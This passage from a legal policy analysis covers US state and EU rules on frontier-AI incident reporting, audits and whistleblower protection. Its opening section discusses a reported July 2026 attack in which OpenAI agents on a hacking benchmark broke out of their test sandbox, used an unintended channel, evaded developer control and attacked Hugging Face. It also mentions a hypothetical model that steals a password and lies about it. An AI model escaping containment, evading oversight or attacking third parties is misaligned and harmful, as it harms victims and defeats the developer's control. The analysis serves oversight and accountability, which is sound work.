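The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the most prominent event that might meet the California definition. OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July, so the 15-day reporting period would have ended on 5 August at the latest.

The models first have to be "frontier models". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI's statement, which identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prerelease model. OpenAI would struggle to deny that its most capable models pass the computing threshold, which also covers unreleased models.

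Two of the four kinds of reportable incident require death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either from the attack. On the public facts, then, neither the clause on weights nor the one on loss of control applies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase "loss of human control" because the models were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them. Her objection matters less for the reporting duty because, even if she is wrong, a loss of control that injures nobody is not reportable under that clause.

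The clause on catastrophic risk is harder to apply. It covers only risks that involve certain conduct, and the attack seems to fit. According to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that the models "launched a cyberattack", and OpenAI learned of it only from the victim. This suggests that no human was meaningfully overseeing the models. The agents also evaded their developer's control.

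The risk must also be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. On the natural reading, such a risk materialises when harm on that scale occurs, and nothing published suggests that the attack came close. A broader reading would cover smaller harm from an event that could foreseeably have become a catastrophe. The legislature's statement that reports should inform authorities of "emerging risks" supports this reading, because that is difficult if companies report only after a widely known disaster. SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally. But a court would probably hesitate to penalise a company for not anticipating the broader reading.

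That leaves the clause on deception, which requires no injury. It has several elements:

| Element | For treating the attack as reportable | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The model subverted controls or monitoring | The agents left an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them | Very little |
| It used deceptive techniques against the developer | The agents used a communication channel that OpenAI had not intended | Finding a gap in a barrier is not the same as deceiving someone |
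| It did so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | The test measured hacking skill, not willingness to deceive OpenAI | The test was designed to make the models find and exploit weaknesses |
| It showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents cooperated to attack a real company | OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test |

The element about testing is the most likely to confuse people, because SB 53 exempts only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception of the developer. If researchers planted a fake password to see whether a model would steal it and lie about it, and the model did, the company would not have to report it. OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model carries out cyberattacks in controlled conditions. OpenAI could argue that breaking out of a sandbox uses the skill that the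 benchmark measures. The state could answer that the test did not call for an attack on a real company, and that the agents had left the evaluation once they were on the public internet.

OpenAI's own statements would help the state establish the last element. The company called the attack "unprecedented" and said it was publishing its findings partly to "help calibrate on what models are now capable of", which suggests that the event changed its view of the danger. Because refusals were switched off, the attack is weaker evidence about released products. But Narayan notes that developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so an internal-risk rule should cover versions without refusals.

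Deception is the weakest part of the case for reporting. If the logs showed agents disguising their traffic or falsifying records to keep OpenAI's staff from noticing, the attack would very probably be reportable. If they showed agents using an open, unmonitored route, it probably would not. OpenAI could therefore have had a defensible reason not to file, although filing would have been more prudent. The argument for reporting would have been much easier under New York's original definition, which included control failures and autonomous behaviour that increased the risk of harm.

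It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report with Cal OES. In the EU, OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted incident reports, according to Virkkunen. The Commission would have struggled to punish a late report in July, because Code signatories were still in their grace period.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Besides incident reports, large developers send both states confidential summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. These are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling Cal OES in writing, while in New York, DIGIT has to agree to it.

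These summaries are the states' main source of information on unreleased models because the other documents are mostly required only when a model is released. A company must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year, to write its code and run its experiments, without publishing a report on it. According to Narayan, most of the agents in the July attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

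Companies must submit a quarterly summary of any assessment of internal risk, but this duty does not itself set how often they must carry out assessments. That depends on the framework, which must describe how the company assesses and manages internal risk. If the framework provides for one assessment a year, three of the four quarterly summaries could contain nothing new.

The second weakness is that the meaning of "internal use" is unclear. The definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model separately, so a company could argue that testing a prerelease model is development, not use, and leave out the kind of work that led to the July attack. The term should probably be read to include testing, since one of the ten framework subjects is the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight, and a model can do that in a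 test as easily as in daily work. Cal OES or DIGIT could clarify this in guidance before a company relies on the narrow reading.

Neither act specifies how long or detailed a summary must be. Even a short one can be useful if an official compares it with other evidence. After an escape like the one in July, the developer's next summary should discuss how well the company isolates its test environments. If it doesn't, the company may not have reassessed a risk it had just seen in practice, or it may have left the reassessment out of the summary. The ban on misleading statements also covers these summaries, so the Attorney General could seek a penalty for a misleading one.

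### Public reports, secrecy and the first annual summary

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too. In California they use the same online portal as developers, and Cal OES accepts their reports confidentially. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal. DIGIT will also take public reports. Victims can therefore report an attack that the developer has missed or kept quiet about. Hugging Face knew about the July attack before OpenAI did, so it could have reported it first. However, the agencies must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. A victim will also rarely know which company's model attacked it.

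Outsiders cannot obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through public records requests, because California and New York exempt them from their public records laws. The California legislature explained that disclosing the contents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of an unfixed weakness, but it applies less to the fact that a company filed a report, which would be enough to settle whether OpenAI reported the July attack.

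The public may learn a little from annual summaries. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports begin a year later. California's first report could be the earliest official count of critical safety incidents anywhere, but it will cover only reviewed incidents, so it would leave out a tip from the public that nobody at Cal OES read. SB 53 does not require the agency to break down the total by type of incident, by whether the model was in internal use, or by whether a developer or an outsider reported the incident. Cal OES could publish how many reports came from developers and how many from outsiders without identifying anyone, and this would show how often outsiders noticed what developers had not reported.

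### What a low number would mean

A total of zero or one in Cal OES's first summary would not show that the models had behaved well, because the law's definition of a reportable incident does not cover every incident. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". If none of the 80 injured anyone or involved deception, OpenAI could have complied with the law without filing any reports.

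A low number of reports can also result from poor monitoring. For example, two developers might each have five reportable incidents in a year, but one detects 90% of its incidents and the other detects 20%. If both report everything they find, the first will file 4.5 reports on average and the second will file one. There is also about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) that the second will file none, and its record will then look the same as that of a developer that had no incidents.

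The supervisor therefore needs something to compare the number of reports with. It could check reports against complaints from victims, what the same company has told another authority, and press coverage, which prompted some of the AI Office's questions in November. It could also look at the company's framework, which in California and New York must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company promises in its framework that staff will review every security alert within a day, the records of those reviews would show whether it was monitoring carefully during a year without reports. Cal OES would need the Attorney General's help to get those records.

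The number of events that a company investigated and decided not to report, with a short reason for each, might be more useful than the number of reports. A company with 80 such events and no reports would at least show that it was looking for incidents. DIGIT could probably require companies to disclose this under its power to add reporting duties. It would have to avoid counting a long list against a company, or companies would have a reason to investigate less.

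## Independent audits that state law requires or recognizes

An independent auditor can go inside a developer to see what its reports leave out, which no state agency can do. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California passed two laws in September 2026 that set rules for AI auditors but do not require developers to use one. New York's lawmakers considered requiring a yearly audit but dropped the idea. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law-firm briefing, describes the Illinois act as a step beyond self-reported compliance to independent verification.

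### What the Illinois auditor must examine

The text of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, which covers frameworks and transparency. The auditor must therefore check whether the company published a framework on all ten subjects, followed it, reviewed it within the year and published the required reports on new models.

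Section 10 also covers the summaries of internal-use risk that the company sends the state. The auditor can compare each summary with the full assessment behind it, which would make the summaries much more reliable evidence about unreleased models.

The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check it. An auditor might find an unreported incident anyway, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, but the act does not require the auditor to report it to the state.

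The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its duty would start on 1 April. The act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

### Independence and access

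Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must list the staff involved and disclose any conflicts of interest they have. It must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract with the developer would count. An auditor could apparently check a framework it had helped write, or assign someone who had worked for the developer a month earlier. The developer chooses the auditor and can switch the next year without giving a reason. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission appoints the outside experts who evaluate a model on its behalf.

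The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable for material such as the details of a biological weapons test, but auditors normally keep records of the evidence behind their conclusions. If the restrictions prevent that, nobody can check the auditor's work later.

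### What follows a bad report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can request access to the report, but only in redacted form. The act's secrecy provisions also cover unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that the state obtains, so its drafters seem to have expected the Attorney General to get some, presumably by subpoena.

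A company may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. For example, it could redact the details of a security flaw, but it would struggle to justify redacting the conclusion that it had violated its framework.

The auditor must describe and explain material deviations and recommend improvements. The company doesn't have to adopt the recommendations, and an unfavorable report is not itself a violation. But the Attorney General can sue over the underlying breach for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same penalties apply to a company that fails to have the audit done.

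Suppose a developer, Company C, promises to run a cyberattack test before every release. It makes 60 releases in a year and skips the test before three minor ones. An auditor could reasonably find that Company C had substantially complied. The auditor might also leave out the three lapses, because it has to report only material deviations, and the Attorney General might then never learn of them. The penalty clause, however, makes no exception for substantial compliance or immaterial lapses. If a court treated each skipped test as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $7 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others).

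An audit also affects later cases about false statements. Illinois has the same good-faith exception as California and New York. If an auditor told Company C that it was not following its framework, and the company then announced that it was, it could hardly claim good faith. A clean report would strengthen that claim, even if the auditor had missed something.

A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by complying with a designated federal law or guidance document, but only if that law or document requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

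### California's two laws

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both laws assign duties to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's internal administration. Neither requires an AI developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing the risks of AI. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the responsible state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements and criteria. The agency must consider each applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The organizations may charge market rates but may not tie their fees to the result of an assessment. Each must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but need not report what it found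 at particular companies.

LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the bill, under which certification could have given developers a legal presumption in their favour when someone sued over harm. In the enacted law, a company's audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A developer could tell a jury about its audit, and the injured person could answer that the audit had missed the fault that caused the injury.

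That clause covers lawsuits alleging that AI caused harm. An Attorney General who sues a company under SB 53 for violating its framework doesn't have to show harm, so the clause would probably not apply. The company could still offer the audit as ordinary evidence.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering. The act, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary audit of a developer's compliance with SB 53 appears to qualify. An audit done only for Illinois might not, since auditors register by listing the California laws they work under.

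The independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor may not have any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, may not evaluate its own work, and may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. People working on the audit may not discuss jobs with the company during the audit. The final act lets them accept a job there as soon as the audit ends, though an earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. Licensed accountants satisfy these rules by following their own professional standards.

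| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration required from 1 January 2029 |
| Must a developer hire an auditor? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Who gets the audit report? | The public and the state, with redactions | Not specified | The audited company |
| Legal effect of an audit | No automatic effect | Relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm | None specified |

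A developer can still bind itself to audits in California, because skipping an annual audit promised in its SB 53 framework is a violation.

### The audit that New York dropped

New York's bill originally required audits, and the definitions in an earlier version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, refer to an "audit report". Lawmakers removed the requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025, so it was already gone when the March 2026 amendment was made. The definition of redactions in the version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer mentions an audit report. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* attributes the removal to concerns about cost and effectiveness.

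The final law keeps only California's requirement on outside checking, which is that developers describe their use of third parties in the framework and in each model's transparency report. DIGIT can add reporting duties by rule, but a rule that forced companies to commission audits would be hard to defend as a reporting requirement. DIGIT could more plausibly require developers to submit any audit reports they already have.

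New York also dropped a provision that would have helped auditors. An earlier State Senate text required a developer's safety protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. The final law requires detail but sets no such test, and neither do the California and Illinois acts.

### How an audit would change a supervisor's work

An audit would give a state official an account from someone who has seen the company's internal records, which New York's center at Binghamton can't offer because its researchers work from public information. The audit would also help an Attorney General write a narrower subpoena, one that requests records of the three releases Company C made without first running its test rather than all of its testing records.

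Illinois's audits will also help California and New York, because the largest developers will probably publish one framework for all three states. An audit that found a company had broken its framework would alert the other two states' Attorneys General, though each would still have to prove the breach in court.

The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. These details matter because a supervisor would have little reason to rely on a clean report from an auditor that read policies and interviewed managers but never looked at a test log. California's AB 1405 goes further and requires auditors to describe what they did not assess and any material gaps in their access.

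A harder problem is that the company chooses its auditor. An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to call a serious lapse minor. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but in the United States a federal oversight board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. SB 315 creates no such inspector and sets no penalty for careless auditors. Starting in 2029, California will let anyone report a registered auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

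Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which cover matters such as planning the work and gathering evidence, but not how good a test for biological weapons skills has to be. The auditor will therefore mostly compare the company with its own framework. A company with a loosely worded framework could hardly fail to be found in substantial compliance. The audit must also assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework, and this assessment might reveal more about such a company.

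An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write such standards, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 813*. The enacted law replaces the commission with working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and lets applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Two designated organisations could therefore assess the same model quite differently.

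### Support and objections

Few legislators opposed these laws. Illinois's Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and California's Senate gave SB 813 final approval by 37 to 0. The idea for SB 813 came from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

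Business groups were more doubtful. The Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, wrote that the AI industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 1405*. At a July 2025 hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature. She argued that auditors had no objective standards, and that a registry without them would lead to audits of uneven quality and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on.

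The Chamber's objection has considerable merit. The legislature delayed the registry from 2027 to 2029 and added rules on competence, which should help, but an auditor can still join by supplying information and paying a fee, without passing a skills test. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but customers may not read it. However, waiting for standards would also have a drawback, because auditors are unlikely to develop good methods until someone hires them.

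The expense is easier to defend for the companies that Illinois covers, which all have revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as part of an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. Companies could therefore have to pay for similar checks more than once. To limit this, SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have already obtained under substantially similar requirements.

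## Channels through which AI employees can report to regulators

An engineer assigned to run a promised test knows the same day whether it was run, whereas an auditor visits once a year and reads the records the company has kept. The EU, California and New York each have a channel through which whistleblowers, people who disclose wrongdoing from inside an organisation, can report to an authority. The channels differ in who may use them and in what protection the law gives someone whose employer finds out.

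### What an insider can add

The AI Office caught Company A, a fictional developer that filed samples from the wrong version of its model, only because a reviewer noticed a date. It then needed two information requests and an evaluation to establish that nobody had run the test. If someone on the evaluation team had sent a message saying "nobody tested the final version, so ask for February's computing records", the Office could have requested the right records immediately. The Commission would still have needed those records to prove the breach, but officials who knew they existed could also have noticed if the company left them out of its reply.

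The chance that a regulator hears about a problem from an employee depends on how many people know about it and how safe each of them feels reporting it. Suppose twelve employees know about a skipped test and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 46%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 10%, the combined chance would rise to about 72%. If only three people knew, it would be about 14% at the original rate. Colleagues talk, so real decisions are not independent, but the example shows why modest protection could matter and why a company with something to hide would tell few people.

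| | AI Office tool | California Attorney General's hotline | Cal OES portal | DIGIT, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People with a professional connection to a provider | Anyone who knows of a possible breach of law; covered employees can also report catastrophic dangers | Anyone | Anyone |
| What they can report | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of law, and some dangers | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
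| Can they stay anonymous? | Yes | No guarantee in SB 53 | Confidential, but no guarantee of anonymity | No guarantee in the act |
| Can officials reply? | Yes, through a secure inbox | SB 53 has no provision for it | SB 53 has no provision for it | The act has no provision for it |
| What must happen next | No published deadline | Referral to an appropriate authority | Nothing; Cal OES may review the report | Nothing; DIGIT may review the report |

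### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Commission launched its AI Act whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025, about eight months before it could enforce the rules on models. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Customers and campaigners can use a separate complaints tool, but their complaints must concern an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Complainants must also give their names and contact details (European Commission, *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

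A whistleblower can write to the EU's AI Office in any official EU language, attach documents and withhold their name. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which the person can follow the report's progress and answer questions while remaining anonymous. This two-way contact is probably the tool's most useful feature, because officials can't ask the sender of an unsigned letter for details. If someone reports only that "the cyberattack test was skipped", an official can ask which version of the model the team should have tested and who approved the release.

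The Commission says it has documented procedures for protecting whistleblowers' identities. On its page, it doesn't give a deadline for a reply or promise that every report will lead to an inquiry.

Even when a tip is encrypted, a regulator's follow-up requests can reveal who sent it. If only three employees had access to a test log and the AI Office asked the company for that exact log, the company could easily guess where the tip came from. The Office could reduce this risk by asking for every test record from a three-month period, even if it wanted only one.

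### Protection in the EU since August 2026

People who used the European Commission's whistleblower tool in its first months had little legal protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not yet protect them from employers who retaliated because a report broke a non-disclosure agreement. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026.

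The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to prohibit retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU laws. It covers employees, former staff, contractors and shareholders, as well as relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. Whistleblowers must have had reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true. They may report to an authority without telling their employer first, and they are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If the employer dismisses them afterwards, it must prove that it did so for other reasons. The directive protects people who go public only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

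The directive protects reports about breaches of the Act, but a company can violate its own framework without breaching the Act. An employee who reported that Company A had never tested its final model would probably have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of Article 55, which requires model evaluation. An employee who reported that the company had missed a voluntary target, such as publishing test results within a month, might not.

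A bigger problem is that employees' legal protection depends on where they work. Member states put the directive into national law, so an employee of Mistral AI in Paris can rely on French courts. An engineer at an American company in San Francisco can send a report through the tool, but a European court is unlikely to be able to reinstate them if they are fired. California's SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General and federal authorities but does not mention foreign regulators. US trade-secret law protects confidential reports to federal, state and local officials, but not to foreign ones. Many of the people best placed to inform the AI Office would therefore have to rely mainly on anonymity for protection.

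### California's two routes

The main route in California is the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which predates SB 53. It takes calls about possible violations of state or federal law, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. SB 53 lets covered employees use it to report that a developer has violated the act or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

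The Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis by the Institute for Law & AI. When a company violates its framework, the referral is simple because only the Attorney General's office can sue. It is unclear who should act on a danger that breaks no law. The institute points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, Cal OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

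The other route is the public portal for critical safety incidents, linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A skipped test isn't a critical safety incident, so the portal is a poor fit for reports that a company isn't following its safety framework.

An employee's protection can also depend on where they report. The institute explains that existing law protects any employee who reports a legal violation to Cal OES, because it is a government agency. But SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns only of a catastrophic danger if they report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An employee who sent that warning to Cal OES might lose this protection, even though the office receives reports on the same subject.

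SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests but allows officials to share them with other parts of government, as they can with incident reports. Officials must first consider a list of risks, which does not mention revealing the employee's identity, although the act protects that identity in the Attorney General's annual report. The older law governing the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review of the call. A caller who needs more certainty would be safer not giving a name.

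SB 53 sets stricter requirements for reporting inside the company. Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously, send them monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except those the employee has accused. An employee may therefore hear more from the employer than from the state. The internal reports could also help a regulator. For example, if an Attorney General subpoenaed them and found warnings about a skipped test, the company's directors would find it hard to claim they hadn't known.

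### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This could mean only the staff who work on catastrophic risk, or it could also include anyone responsible for information security, since the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects that the courts may have to decide.

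Most engineers at a large developer work on other things, such as products, data or computing infrastructure, so they fall outside the definition. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, still protects them, as it covers any employee who has reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law. SB 53 made it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, so any engineer there can now report a breach to the state with legal protection.

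| Who reports | Does California law protect a report that the company broke its framework? | Does it protect a warning about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| A member of the team that tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| A security engineer who guards model weights | Yes | Probably |
| A product engineer | Yes, under the general law | No |
| A contractor hired to attack the model | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | No, unless a court treats them as a covered employee |
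| Someone who has left the company | Unclear | Unclear |

Excluding contractors is hard to justify, because developers often use them to test models. An earlier version of SB 53 protected "employees and contractors" of large developers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted version refers only to employees. The institute suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are really employees. Staff of an outside evaluation company would have a weaker argument.

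A company can sue former staff over a confidentiality agreement, and it is unclear whether SB 53 protects them. The law prohibits developers from enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A former safety researcher would argue that this applies to an agreement they signed while employed, and the company would answer that they are no longer an employee.

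A critic quoted in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* complained that lawmakers had "winnowed down" the protection to certain people in certain parts of a company. The institute sees one advantage in protecting a narrow group. Its members are the best placed to judge the risk, so their reports should be better informed. The criticism is strongest for warnings about danger, which mostly concern whether a framework is adequate. The general law largely covers other employees who report that a company has broken its framework, but not contractors.

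### What a worker can win in California

Under SB 53, a covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue the company. Only the Attorney General can enforce the rest of the law, according to the National Law Review.

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, makes a retaliation case easier to win than an ordinary dismissal claim. Suppose a test engineer tells the Attorney General on 1 March that the company skipped a promised biological-weapons test, and three weeks later the company includes her in a round of redundancies. She only has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A January redundancy list that included her might be enough, but a manager's recollection probably would not be.

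The employee can also ask the court for a temporary order, for example to keep her job while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in effect during an appeal. The company may still discipline her for something unrelated.

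An employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit can receive damages, and the court may order the company to pay her lawyers. According to the institute, California's Labor Commissioner can also fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking a framework. A $10,000 fine is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, so the threat of a lawsuit has to be the main deterrent.

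### New York's general law

The final RAISE Act does not protect employees from retaliation, which none of its ten sections mentions in the text published by the New York State Senate. *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025), published by Whistleblower Network News in May, described a clause in the original bill that protected staff who reported activities that posed a substantial risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later removed the clause, according to MultiState.

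New York's unusually broad general whistleblower law partly fills the gap, because the RAISE Act leaves rights under other laws intact. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law defines "employee" to include former employees and independent contractors (New York State Department of Labor, *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*). It protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety (Nixon Peabody, *New York expands protections for whistleblowers*, 2021), even if the danger threatens fewer than 50 people.

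From 1 January 2027, a contractor in Company B's Manhattan office could therefore report a breach of the company's safety framework to a state agency with protection that a contractor at its San Francisco headquarters would lack. The Manhattan contractor would usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell the company first, but section 740 makes exceptions, such as when they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence. Someone who wins a case can get their job back, lost pay and, if the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages.

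DIGIT's public reporting channel will be less useful to an employee who wants to report a skipped test, because its form is for critical safety incidents and has no obvious place for that information. The New York Attorney General's new AI unit would be a better choice, since it can subpoena the test records. DIGIT could improve its channel without new legislation by accepting reports about frameworks and adding an anonymous inbox like the AI Office's.

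### Why employees may still stay silent

SB 53's definition of danger is hard for an individual to apply. The institute notes that the act's wording would not protect a warning about a risk of 49 deaths, of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, or of a large cyberattack directed by a human. An engineer worried about a new kind of model can rarely estimate how many people it might kill, and could lose their protection by guessing wrong.

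The internal channel carries a similar risk. A covered employee may use it if they believe in good faith that something is wrong, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause", a stricter test. An employee could therefore follow the company's procedure correctly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and punished them. SB 53 does not expressly prohibit companies from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

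Vague frameworks discourage reports too, because an employee cannot easily tell whether the company has broken a loosely worded promise.

Confidentiality agreements are now less of a legal obstacle to reporting. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. SB 53 now prohibits agreements that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but it doesn't expressly protect someone who talks to a journalist. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also finds it unclear whether Congress counts as a "federal authority" under the law.

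Shares that an employee has not yet earned may be the stronger deterrent to reporting. If an engineer will receive $3 million in shares over the next three years by staying, even a 10% chance of losing their job for reporting is an expected loss of $300,000. They might recover the money in court, but only after a long case that could make other AI companies reluctant to hire them. California doesn't offer a reward to offset this risk, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

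A report can also fail because the official reading it doesn't understand it. For example, a tester might write that the team had run a biological test "with refusals on and no elicitation", meaning that the model could decline to answer and nobody had tried hard to draw out its abilities. An official without technical training might not realise that the result was nearly worthless. For this reason, the institute urges Cal OES and the Attorney General to obtain specialised expertise.

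### Figures on use

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have published the number of reports it has received from AI employees. California's first figures should come from the Attorney General, who must produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor beginning on 1 January 2027. The report will contain "anonymized and aggregated" information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

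The first count could easily mislead because it leaves out reports made only to the company, reports from engineers who are not covered employees, and reports that nobody at the Attorney General's office has reviewed. As with incident reports, a total of zero would prove little, since staff might be afraid to use the channel or unaware of it. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, although Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) incorrectly describes this as a duty to notify all employees. The Attorney General could make the figures more useful by also publishing how many reports led to an investigation and how many came from staff who are not covered employees.

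### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal law could protect AI workers wherever in the United States they live. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties, and LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB1792* lists an identical bill in the House. It would prohibit retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that the bill would cover current and former employees. It also says that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage reports to the federal government, including Congress. Covering former employees, and workers in every state, would settle two points that SB 53 leaves open.

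The bill would help less with checking compliance with frameworks. No federal law requires a developer to have a framework, so an employee who knew only that a company had skipped a promised test might have to show that skipping it created a danger or broke some other law.

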